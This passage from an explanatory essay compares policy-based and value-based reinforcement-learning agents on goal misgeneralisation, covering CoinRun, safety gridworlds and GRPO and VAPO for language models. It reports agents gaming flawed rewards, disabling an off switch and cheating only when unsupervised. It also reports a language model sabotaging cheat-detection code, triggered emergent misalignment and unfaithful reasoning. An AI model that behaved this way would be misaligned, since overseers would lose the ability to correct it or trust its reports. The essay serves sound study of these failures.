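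The proof relies on the adversary being able to choose the levels that occur after training. The agent's regret in those levels therefore cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The agent observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε after training. If the agent cannot observe everything about the level, there may be no policy that is optimal in every level, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

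Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well. An agent gets no reward in a maze with no route to the cheese, so an adversary that minimised return could choose such mazes, from which the agent would learn nothing. The regret in an impossible maze is zero because no other policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid environments based on the earlier experiments. In one, cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, but 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. All agents learned with PPO, and only the choice of levels differed.

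When levels were drawn at random, agents generalised as intended only if distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, or 1% in the dish task. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a reliable rule. Two methods that choose high-regret levels usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner task, both methods worked when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing.

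The methods depend on good estimates of regret, which require knowing the best possible return. When the researchers calculated that return exactly, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. Normally, a designer would have to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, using that estimate made ACCEL do worse than random sampling. The agent rarely earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates of both the best return and the regret were too low.

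The adversary also has to be able to find or create the revealing levels. When the original set contained none and ACCEL's changes could not produce any, its agents misgeneralised too. When its changes could produce them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original set contained none. The designer does not need to know the proxy in advance, but does need a training environment that can include situations where the proxy fails, and a reward that is still correct in those situations.

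## Whether policies and value functions acquire different goals

The agents that ran past the coin and collected useless keys were trained with PPO, so they chose their actions with a policy. One could argue that value-based agents would have stayed closer to the intended goal. A value-based agent acts on the return it predicts, and training makes its predictions match the true reward. If the predictions stay accurate after the environment changes, the agent will go wherever the reward now is, whereas a policy-based agent may have learned only the movements that used to lead to the reward.

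The corridor with signs gives this argument some support. A policy does not need the signs that show the rewards, because the left reward was always at least twice the right one in training. A Q-network needs them to predict returns accurately, because the rewards varied between episodes. From cell 5, for example, going left is worth 0.656 times the number on the left sign, and going right is worth the number on the right sign.

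Suppose a Q-network has learned all such rules exactly. We freeze it and swap the rewards and signs, so that the left exit gives 2 and the right exit gives 4. In cell 5 the agent compares 1.31 for left with 4 for right, and correctly goes right. In cell 4 it compares 1.46 for left with 1.18 for right, and still goes left. The value for right is too low because in training, turning round was always best after stepping right from cell 4, so the agent learned that this step is worth 0.590 times the left number. The same happens in cells 2 and 3.

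Learning values therefore corrected the agent's choice in one of the four cells, even though all its predictions were exact in training. It helped in that cell only because the rewards had varied. In CoinRun, the coin's reward and position never varied in training, so an agent can predict its return without looking for the coin.

### The critic in CoinRun

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, so Langosco and colleagues could examine what a value function had learned in CoinRun. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage.

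They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The wall at the end of the level had at least as much influence as the coin. Maps of these influences are hard to interpret, since dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore considered only the size of each influence, not its direction, and acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

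PPO's critic is partly right to ignore the coin, because it predicts the return of the current policy. If that policy will run past a coin in the middle of a level, the coin adds little to the return, and an accurate critic should mostly ignore it. The critic is more clearly wrong at the end of a level with no coin there, where it predicts a high return but the agent will probably get nothing.

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the actor and the critic had learned the same goal. They replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The actor instead went through the wall and continued to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

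The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The two shared all but their final layers, so the same features supported two different proxies. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

This experiment is evidence against the assumption that value estimates stay accurate after a shift, but it does not show what a DQN agent would do. The critic never chose an action, and it estimated the values of states rather than actions. It also learned from the experience of a PPO policy, whereas a DQN agent would explore differently and train on older data.

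Still, training on these levels would not necessarily make a DQN agent prefer the coin. A Q-function that responds to the coin and one that responds to the end of the level can make the same predictions on every training level, and both can satisfy the Bellman equation there. If a value-based agent learned the same estimates as PPO's critic, it would go to the wall and stay there, which the designers did not intend either.

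To settle the question, someone would have to train policy-based and value-based agents on the same levels and then move the coin. Brown and Young trained all their maze agents with PPO, and they name action-value methods such as DQN as important future work.

### Whether the agent represents the coin at all

An agent cannot pursue or value a coin that its network does not detect. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this problem in a PPO agent. The study repeated the CoinRun test but let the agent ask for help from an expert agent trained with coins in random places.

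At first the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed it was uncertain. This improved its score, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked better.

To find out how well a good rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The policy that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the activity in the penultimate layer of the original agent's network asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

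Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the policy that received this state may have relied on ledges because they were a more useful cue than the coin. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the internal state would test this more directly.

If they are right, replacing the agent's final layer with one that estimates action values would not have helped, because that layer would still have received no information about the coin. A value-based agent would learn its own features, but in these training levels it could also predict its return without detecting the coin. The researchers suspect that PPO fails to capture features that are not immediately relevant to reward. They did not test a value-based agent, so we cannot tell from their results whether this weakness is specific to PPO.

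### Two families in the safety gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compared the two families directly on other problems. It trained A2C (an actor-critic method) and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) in a series of small grids. Each grid has a reward that trains the agent and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

In four of the grids the reward is flawed, and both agents exploited the flaw. They took a forbidden shortcut when a supervisor was absent. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over a checkpoint instead of completing laps. They pushed a box to where they could not retrieve it, and stood in a cell that made dry tomato plants look watered. Predicting reward accurately does not protect an agent from a badly chosen reward, because an accurate prediction reproduces the flaw.

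In another grid, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The test introduces a distribution shift by moving the bridge one cell up or down. A successful crossing gives a reward of 50, minus 1 for each step. Rainbow's average return in the test was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Both agents ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall. These were capability failures, so they are weak evidence about the agents' goals.

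In the off-switch grid, the route to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. The agent can first detour to a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so Rainbow, the value-based agent, came closer to the intended goal here.

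The policy-based agent, A2C, had an advantage over the value-based agent, Rainbow, in a grid with two boxes. In one version, an opponent predicts which box the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other, so the agent has to choose unpredictably. A2C learned to choose between the boxes with suitable probabilities. Rainbow doesn't learn action probabilities, so it learned to bump into a wall until a random exploratory move took it to a box. This worked well only until the random moves became rare.

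*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in these grids. In the grid with the absent supervisor, one agent averaged 25.80 on the visible reward but only 12.30 on the hidden one. In the off-switch grid, the same agent's visible reward averaged −1.64 and varied greatly between episodes, which suggests that it usually left the button alone and that the interruption stopped it about half the time. Acting through a policy does not always lead an agent to press the button.

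### When someone else changes the agent's actions

Rainbow's behaviour in the off-switch grid follows from how Q-learning computes its targets. Suppose a supervisor stands by cell 2 of the original corridor and, 90% of the time, replaces the agent's action there with "right". The left exit gives 4 and the right exit gives 2. From cell 3, going right all the way returns 1.62. Going left returns at most 1.51, because the supervisor usually sends the agent back.

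A Q-learner doesn't account for the supervisor's interventions if it records the actions that are carried out rather than the ones it chose. When the supervisor intervenes, the agent updates its estimate for going right from cell 2. When the supervisor doesn't intervene, it learns that going left from there is worth 3.6. The target for entering cell 2 uses the higher of these estimates, so the agent values going left from cell 3 at 3.24. It therefore keeps entering cell 2, where the supervisor can intervene, and its average return is only 1.20.

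An agent that learns from complete returns can discover that going right gives a higher return, and it then avoids the supervisor. If the supervisor leaves after training and neither agent learns any further, the Q-learner will go left from cell 3 and get a return of 3.24, while the other agent will still go right and get 1.62.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves the general result for tabular Q-learning. A Q-learner that experiences every action in every state infinitely often learns the optimal values for an environment in which nobody changes its actions. It has no incentive to avoid having its actions changed because its value estimates do not reflect these changes.

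Other value-based methods can behave differently. Sarsa's target, for example, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, so its estimates include the effects of future interventions. Virtual Sarsa samples the next action from the agent's own policy, so its estimates do not include those effects.

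They compared these three methods with an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy's parameters and moves towards those that receive more reward. They did not test a policy-gradient method, although one such method, A2C, had behaved like the evolution strategy in the off-switch grid.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. It can complete the task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. To ensure exploration, 10% of the time the environment sends the agent to the option it did not choose.

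The table also gives results from small versions of the off-switch grid and of a grid with a flask of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The average rewards follow from the payoffs above.

| Method | Behaviour in the simulation experiment | Average reward there | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, would cheat in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
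| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, would cheat in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, would cheat in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, cheats only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in the simulation and cheating outside it. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because their cheating makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

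Q-learning and empirical Sarsa both act on value estimates but behaved in opposite ways, so these results do not support a simple ranking of the families. The behaviour depends on whether a method's target includes later changes to the agent's actions. The results also undermine the argument that value-based agents are safer because they predict return accurately. Q-learning left the off switch alone because its estimates omitted the interruptions that would reduce its return, and it drank the whisky because they also omitted the whisky's effect on its later actions.

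Designers can partly control this by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the agent intended instead of the one executed, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment's dynamics and learns to take it into account. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the executed action. Without that change, Rainbow might have learned to press the button too.

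### Planning inside a policy network

Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban suggest that some policies evaluate outcomes rather than only react to what they observe, contrary to an assumption in the argument for value-based agents. In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used an actor-critic method to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it carried out several rounds of computation before each move. The trained agent solved levels it had never seen. It solved more of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, which is consistent with it using the time to plan.

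Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside such a network in 2025. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity where the agent would later walk and in which direction it would push each box. From the probes' predictions, the researchers could often identify a route before the agent followed it. They could also make the agent take another route by changing the activity to represent that route, so the plans influenced the agent's actions. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

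In another 2025 study, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The strength of the activity along a path works much like a value, because it helps determine which competing path survives and when the network drops one.

This agent acts through a policy, but it compares possible routes using a quantity it has learned to compute. A Q-network can output accurate values without working out any consequences, as the Q-table in the corridor does. The type of algorithm therefore doesn't determine whether an agent evaluates outcomes internally.

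Internal planning does not make the intended goal more likely either. If the targets in every training level had been beside the right-hand wall, the network might have learned to plan routes to the wall. The results also come from one kind of network, whose repeated computation suits it to planning. The CoinRun agents had no memory, so we should not assume they plan in the same way.

### Whether agents pursue reward

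In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that we should not expect trained agents to pursue reward itself. In REINFORCE, the reward only scales the update to the policy, so the agent can learn without representing the reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. On Turner's view, the reward strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, so the robot might come to pursue clean floors or full bins. It would learn to pursue the button press only if it had thoughts or behaviour directed at the button for the training to strengthen. Turner argues that being trained with reward doesn't by itself imply that the robot will pursue the button press, though he doesn't claim that this is impossible. His argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

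Critics reply that training reinforces whatever earns reward, including any tendency to work out what will be rewarded. Pursuing a proxy such as clean floors or full bins may fail to earn reward in some training situations, so an agent that pursues reward itself could do better if training is varied enough. This objection is strongest for agents that understand how their training works, which the agents in the grids and mazes do not.

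Turner's argument also applies less well to planners. A planner with a learned reward model searches for actions that lead to high predicted reward, so its designers have built in the pursuit of reward to some extent. But it pursues the reward its model predicts, so the planner in the corridor kept going left when its model still contained the old reward of 4.

Steven Byrnes, who uses reinforcement learning to model the brain, describes agents that imagine possible plans and rate them with a learned value function. Past rewards train this function to rate certain features of the agent's situation highly. The agent then wants whatever its value function rates highly. This could be the reward signal itself, if the agent has a concept of it and has learned to rate it highly, or something that usually came before the reward.

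On this account, a value function matters more in an agent that plans than in one that repeats what worked before, because a planning agent also uses it to evaluate plans it has never tried. A planning robot that valued clean floors could consider pressing the reward button itself and reject the idea, while one that valued the button press might press it without ever having practised doing so.

Behaviour in the tomato grid can look like the pursuit of reward, but it does not settle the dispute. A2C and Rainbow both learned to stand in the cell that made the plants look watered. The grid was small enough for them to find this cell through random moves, and the reward then reinforced going back to it. They did not need to represent the reward or intend to tamper with it.

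A Q-learner explicitly maximises its own estimate of return. Reward only trains that estimate, so after training stops, the Q-learner keeps maximising the estimate regardless of the reward it receives.

### Treating value as reward

Designers can themselves confuse value with reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that if a designer rewards an agent for reaching valuable states, the agent may stay in one of them and never go on to collect the reward that made that state valuable.

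Marklund and colleagues' example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The agent can try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with probability ε.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is M. The agent then returns to the common state.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends 15 steps on average in the common state for each visit to the other two states. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

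If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. The instrumental goal is valuable because the large reward is only one step away. Now suppose that the designer's reward function r̂ mixes the true reward r with the optimal value V∗:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV∗

The constants c > 0 and k only rescale and shift the rewards, so they do not affect which policy is best. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation.

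When β = 0.2, c = 1 and k = 0, the mistaken reward is about 2.6 at the instrumental goal and about 19.8 at the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 2.6 per step, while moving on earns an average of 1.3, so the best policy under the mistaken reward is the worst under the true one. In this example, the best policy changes when β reaches about 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it changes at about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that any conflation, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

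Conflation can arise when a system learns its reward function from human choices. In the usual method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the system is trained as if they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and people choose according to the values of the states reached. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant.

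They find a similar pattern in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because it kept receiving learned reward for being close to success. Unlike the agents in CoinRun, this one did what it was rewarded for.

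Some ways of using values as rewards are safer, such as the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that replacing the reward with the optimal advantage function also preserves the best policy. This function gives the best action in each state a reward of 0 and every other action a penalty, so an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would receive penalties. In their experiments, however, agents did poorly with learned approximations of this function.

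Marklund and colleagues expect conflation to do the most harm where an agent can rarely revisit highly rewarding states but can easily remain in valuable states that give little reward themselves. They proved the result only for their three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. Switching between policy-based and value-based learning would not remove the problem, because either kind of agent would still learn from the wrong reward.

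In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed earlier. The system assumes that people judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and it learns separate reward and value functions from their choices. It could then assign a high value to the top of the ladder without rewarding the agent for staying there. But Marklund and colleagues caution that separating the two functions perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small error was enough to produce the worst policy.

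## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers often train large language models with reward functions learned from human choices. They also use automatic rewards, such as whether the final answer to a mathematical problem is correct. The distinction between policies and value functions still applies when the agent's actions consist of writing text.

### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *VAPO* (ByteDance, 2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are simple, because choosing a token always adds it to the text. The reward normally comes only at the end of the response. If the model also runs commands on a computer, the computer's output becomes part of the text, and the model cannot predict that output with certainty.

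A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model is already a policy before reinforcement learning begins, because its developers have trained it to predict the next token in existing text. A policy-based method can adjust the token probabilities directly. According to *Q-SFT* (2024), learning values differs so much from predicting tokens that developers have to modify the model, for example by adding a new output with untrained weights.

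Another option is to use the logits as action values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) sets up Q-learning this way for a model that writes paths through a network of nodes. The model receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for naming a node that is not adjacent to the previous one.

### GRPO with four sampled answers

PPO's critic is usually a second model about as large as the policy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method has five steps:

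1. The current policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. Each answer receives a reward, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and PPO's clipped objective makes the tokens more or less likely.
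5. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, which is an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which is 408, and the policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 340 + 68 = 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 320 + 68 = 388 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 425 − 24 = 401 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

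The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The average replaces the critic's estimate at the start of the answer, since an accurate critic would predict a return equal to the model's success rate on this question.

Each answer's own reward is part of the average, so this baseline depends on the action. With four answers, this dependence shrinks the average update by a quarter but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes only the penalty.

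GRPO assigns credit less precisely than a good critic could. The second answer contains two correct products and one wrong sum, but GRPO gives all its tokens an advantage of −0.58. Suppose the model's chance of success is 0.25 at the start and 0.6 after the two correct products. An accurate critic would give the products an advantage of +0.35 and the wrong sum −0.6. GRPO relies on other samples to offset the penalty on the products. Here the first answer contains the same products and receives +1.73, so on balance they become more likely.

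DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step. It used a small penalty for diverging from a reference model and replaced that model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from where it started. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, with no stage in between. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

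Developers who train without a critic keep two models in memory instead of three, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but they usually need many more samples per prompt. The group average is probably not the only reason for GRPO's success, since PPO and even REINFORCE also work unexpectedly well on language models, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes.

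### Attempts to bring the critic back

DeepSeek's researchers said they also dropped the critic because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer, which a reasoning model may later correct or contradict.

PPO's difficulties also depend on a setting called λ, which determines how much weight the critic's later errors δ have in an advantage. At the common setting of 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so in a long answer the final reward affects the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's estimates. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the errors add up to the full return minus the critic's estimate, so there is no bootstrapping. When DeepSeek's researchers raised λ from 0.95 to 1 on a set of mathematical problems, PPO went from much worse than GRPO to nearly as good.

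ByteDance's method, VAPO, keeps the critic and changes how it learns. The researchers first train the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy. During reinforcement learning they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a different λ for the policy:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length of the answer)

With λ fixed at 0.95, an advantage depends mainly on about the next 20 tokens. The new formula changes this to about the next twentieth of the answer, or 500 tokens in an answer of 10,000. The table gives 2024 AIME scores for versions of one 32-billion-parameter model.

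| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |

The critic's training clearly matters, but the critic does not account for the whole gap between VAPO and DAPO. VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without this its score falls to 54. The competition has only 30 problems, so a ten-point lead is a difference of three problems. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) raises theoretical doubts about how accurate such a critic can be on long reasoning and how well it generalises.

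As of 2026, the choice between PPO and GRPO still depends on the task and the budget. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping and matched those that used it lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

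*S3AC* (2026) says methods without a critic are still widely used, but reports that a critic helps when a 35-billion-parameter model writes only one answer per question. Its critic-based method maintained its performance, while the alternatives improved at first and then declined.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen critic's estimate of success as the reward. This design could be weak under distribution shift. If the policy starts to write answers that the critic wrongly rates as successful, there is no longer a reward based on correct solutions to expose the mistake. The experiments cover only mathematics and models with 4 billion parameters.

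None of this turns a language model into a value-based agent, because the policy still chooses the tokens.

### Reading a language model as a Q-function

One could object that a language model already contains action values. When the reward includes an entropy bonus, the best policy is a softmax of the action values, and a language model's policy is a softmax of its logits. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft action values for some reward function.

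Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, and the temperature is 1. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the soft value of the state is log(e² + e¹), or about 2.31. Ignoring any penalty for departing from a reference model, an observer can calculate a token's implied reward by subtracting the value of the next state from the token's logit. Unlike the agent in the corridor, the observer doesn't need to learn the transitions, because the next state is the current text with the chosen token added.

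The result is less informative than it sounds because the same probabilities can correspond to different implied rewards. For example, adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the implied rewards by raising the state's value to 12.31. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the implied reward function may not be well behaved.

They use the idea to explain direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. If the model is optimal for a reward r, then for each token

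β log(π / π_ref) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here π is the token's probability under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side is the reward plus a potential-based term like the one Ng and colleagues used for reward shaping. When we sum over a whole response, all the values cancel except V at the prompt. The two responses DPO compares share a prompt, so this term cancels too. DPO can therefore learn which tokens made a response better, even though people judged only whole responses.

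The result tells us little about a model's goals because it refers only to "some reward function" and holds for every language model, including one with random weights. It doesn't establish that a model predicts the reward its developers intended, or that its implied values would stay correct after a change.

### Comparing outcomes in writing

Written reasoning is better evidence that a model trained as a policy can evaluate outcomes. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative solutions, although the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. But its earlier training data included many examples of reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened behaviour the model had already learned.

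Suppose a frozen language model's prompt gives the rules of the corridor and states that the left exit now gives 1 and the right exit 2. Starting in cell 5, the model can write that going left is worth 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656 and going right is worth 2, and then go right. Its policy chooses tokens, but the text they form compares values as the planner did, without any retraining. The model can also account for a closed passage if the prompt mentions it.

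This works only if the model receives information about the change and uses it. The sphere-visiting agent kept following its partner despite receiving penalties, and a language model could likewise ignore a line in its prompt about the change if such lines never mattered in training.

The written comparison might also not determine the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Researchers could test whether the written reasoning determines the answer by editing that reasoning, as others did with the plans inside the Sokoban network, and seeing whether the answer changes.

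### Flawed rewards and tendencies that spread

A language model may misbehave because of a flawed reward or goal misgeneralisation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats these as separate problems in agents built from language models. They differ in whether the reward was already wrong during training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation formally and shows that it can result from training that is ambiguous between two goals. For example, a model could learn to predict whether code is correct or whether human checkers will call it correct. If the checkers make no mistakes during training, both kinds of prediction earn the same reward.

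Flawed rewards are a familiar problem for developers. DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules to reward reasoning because they had seen models exploit learned reward functions in large-scale training. They used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit those rewards too. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

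Training a model with a flawed reward can change its behaviour beyond the tasks where it earned that reward. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real production tasks that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unlike those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

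Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Changing the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable was more effective. The model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour beyond cheating fell by 75% to 90%.

Tendencies can spread beyond the training task without any reward. In *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported using supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They call this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked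 for insecure code for a class.

Both experiments suggest that what a model generalises from a learned behaviour depends partly on what that behaviour implies in its context. Neither shows goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward, because MacDiarmid and colleagues used rewards that the model could exploit and Betley and colleagues used no rewards.

A tendency can also appear only when the prompt contains certain cues. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions with the trigger and to fewer than 0.1% without it. In 2026 Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model that seems to have improved but still shows the old behaviour when the context contains certain cues. They call this conditional misalignment.

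### A test under a correct reward

A cleaner test needs a reward that is correct wherever training applies it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a test from multiple-choice questions in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Each question began with a label, A or B, and the questions were otherwise the same for both labels.

Researchers first used supervised training to give a small model two patterns of behaviour. As "Alice" it correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. After this stage, it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

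The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on those labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

A simple calculation explains the change. Let w be the probability that the model behaves as Alice, and let r₁ and r₂ be the average rewards of Alice and Bob in training. If training changes only the choice between them, the gradient for Alice's preference is

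w(1 − w)(r₁ − r₂)

This is the formula for choosing between left and right in cell 5, with whole patterns of behaviour in place of single actions. It does not include behaviour on questions labelled B.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that training can amplify an initial difference in probability between patterns that earn the same reward. Suppose three patterns have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two earn 1 while the third earns 0. The average reward is 0.8. The gradient for each pattern is its probability times the difference between its reward and this average, which gives 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The gap between the first and second therefore grows, although both earn the same reward. This is a precise example of the earlier premise that something other than reward determines which goal a model learns when several fit the training data.

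Refusing to answer is a doubtful example of competently pursuing a goal. In a variation, the unhelpful pattern was to give the letter after the correct one, which a model can do reliably only if it knows the answer. As before, training on either label worsened performance on the other, so this version comes closer to goal misgeneralisation.

Another experiment labelled questions with years. The three patterns answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the model to the matching pattern each time, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This was partly a result of the experiment's design, since none of the three patterns answered questions from 2027. Still, two rounds of correct reward selected among existing patterns without creating a more general one.

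Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as deliberately artificial. Their experiments establish that such failures are possible, not how often ordinary training causes them.

### What carries over from the mazes

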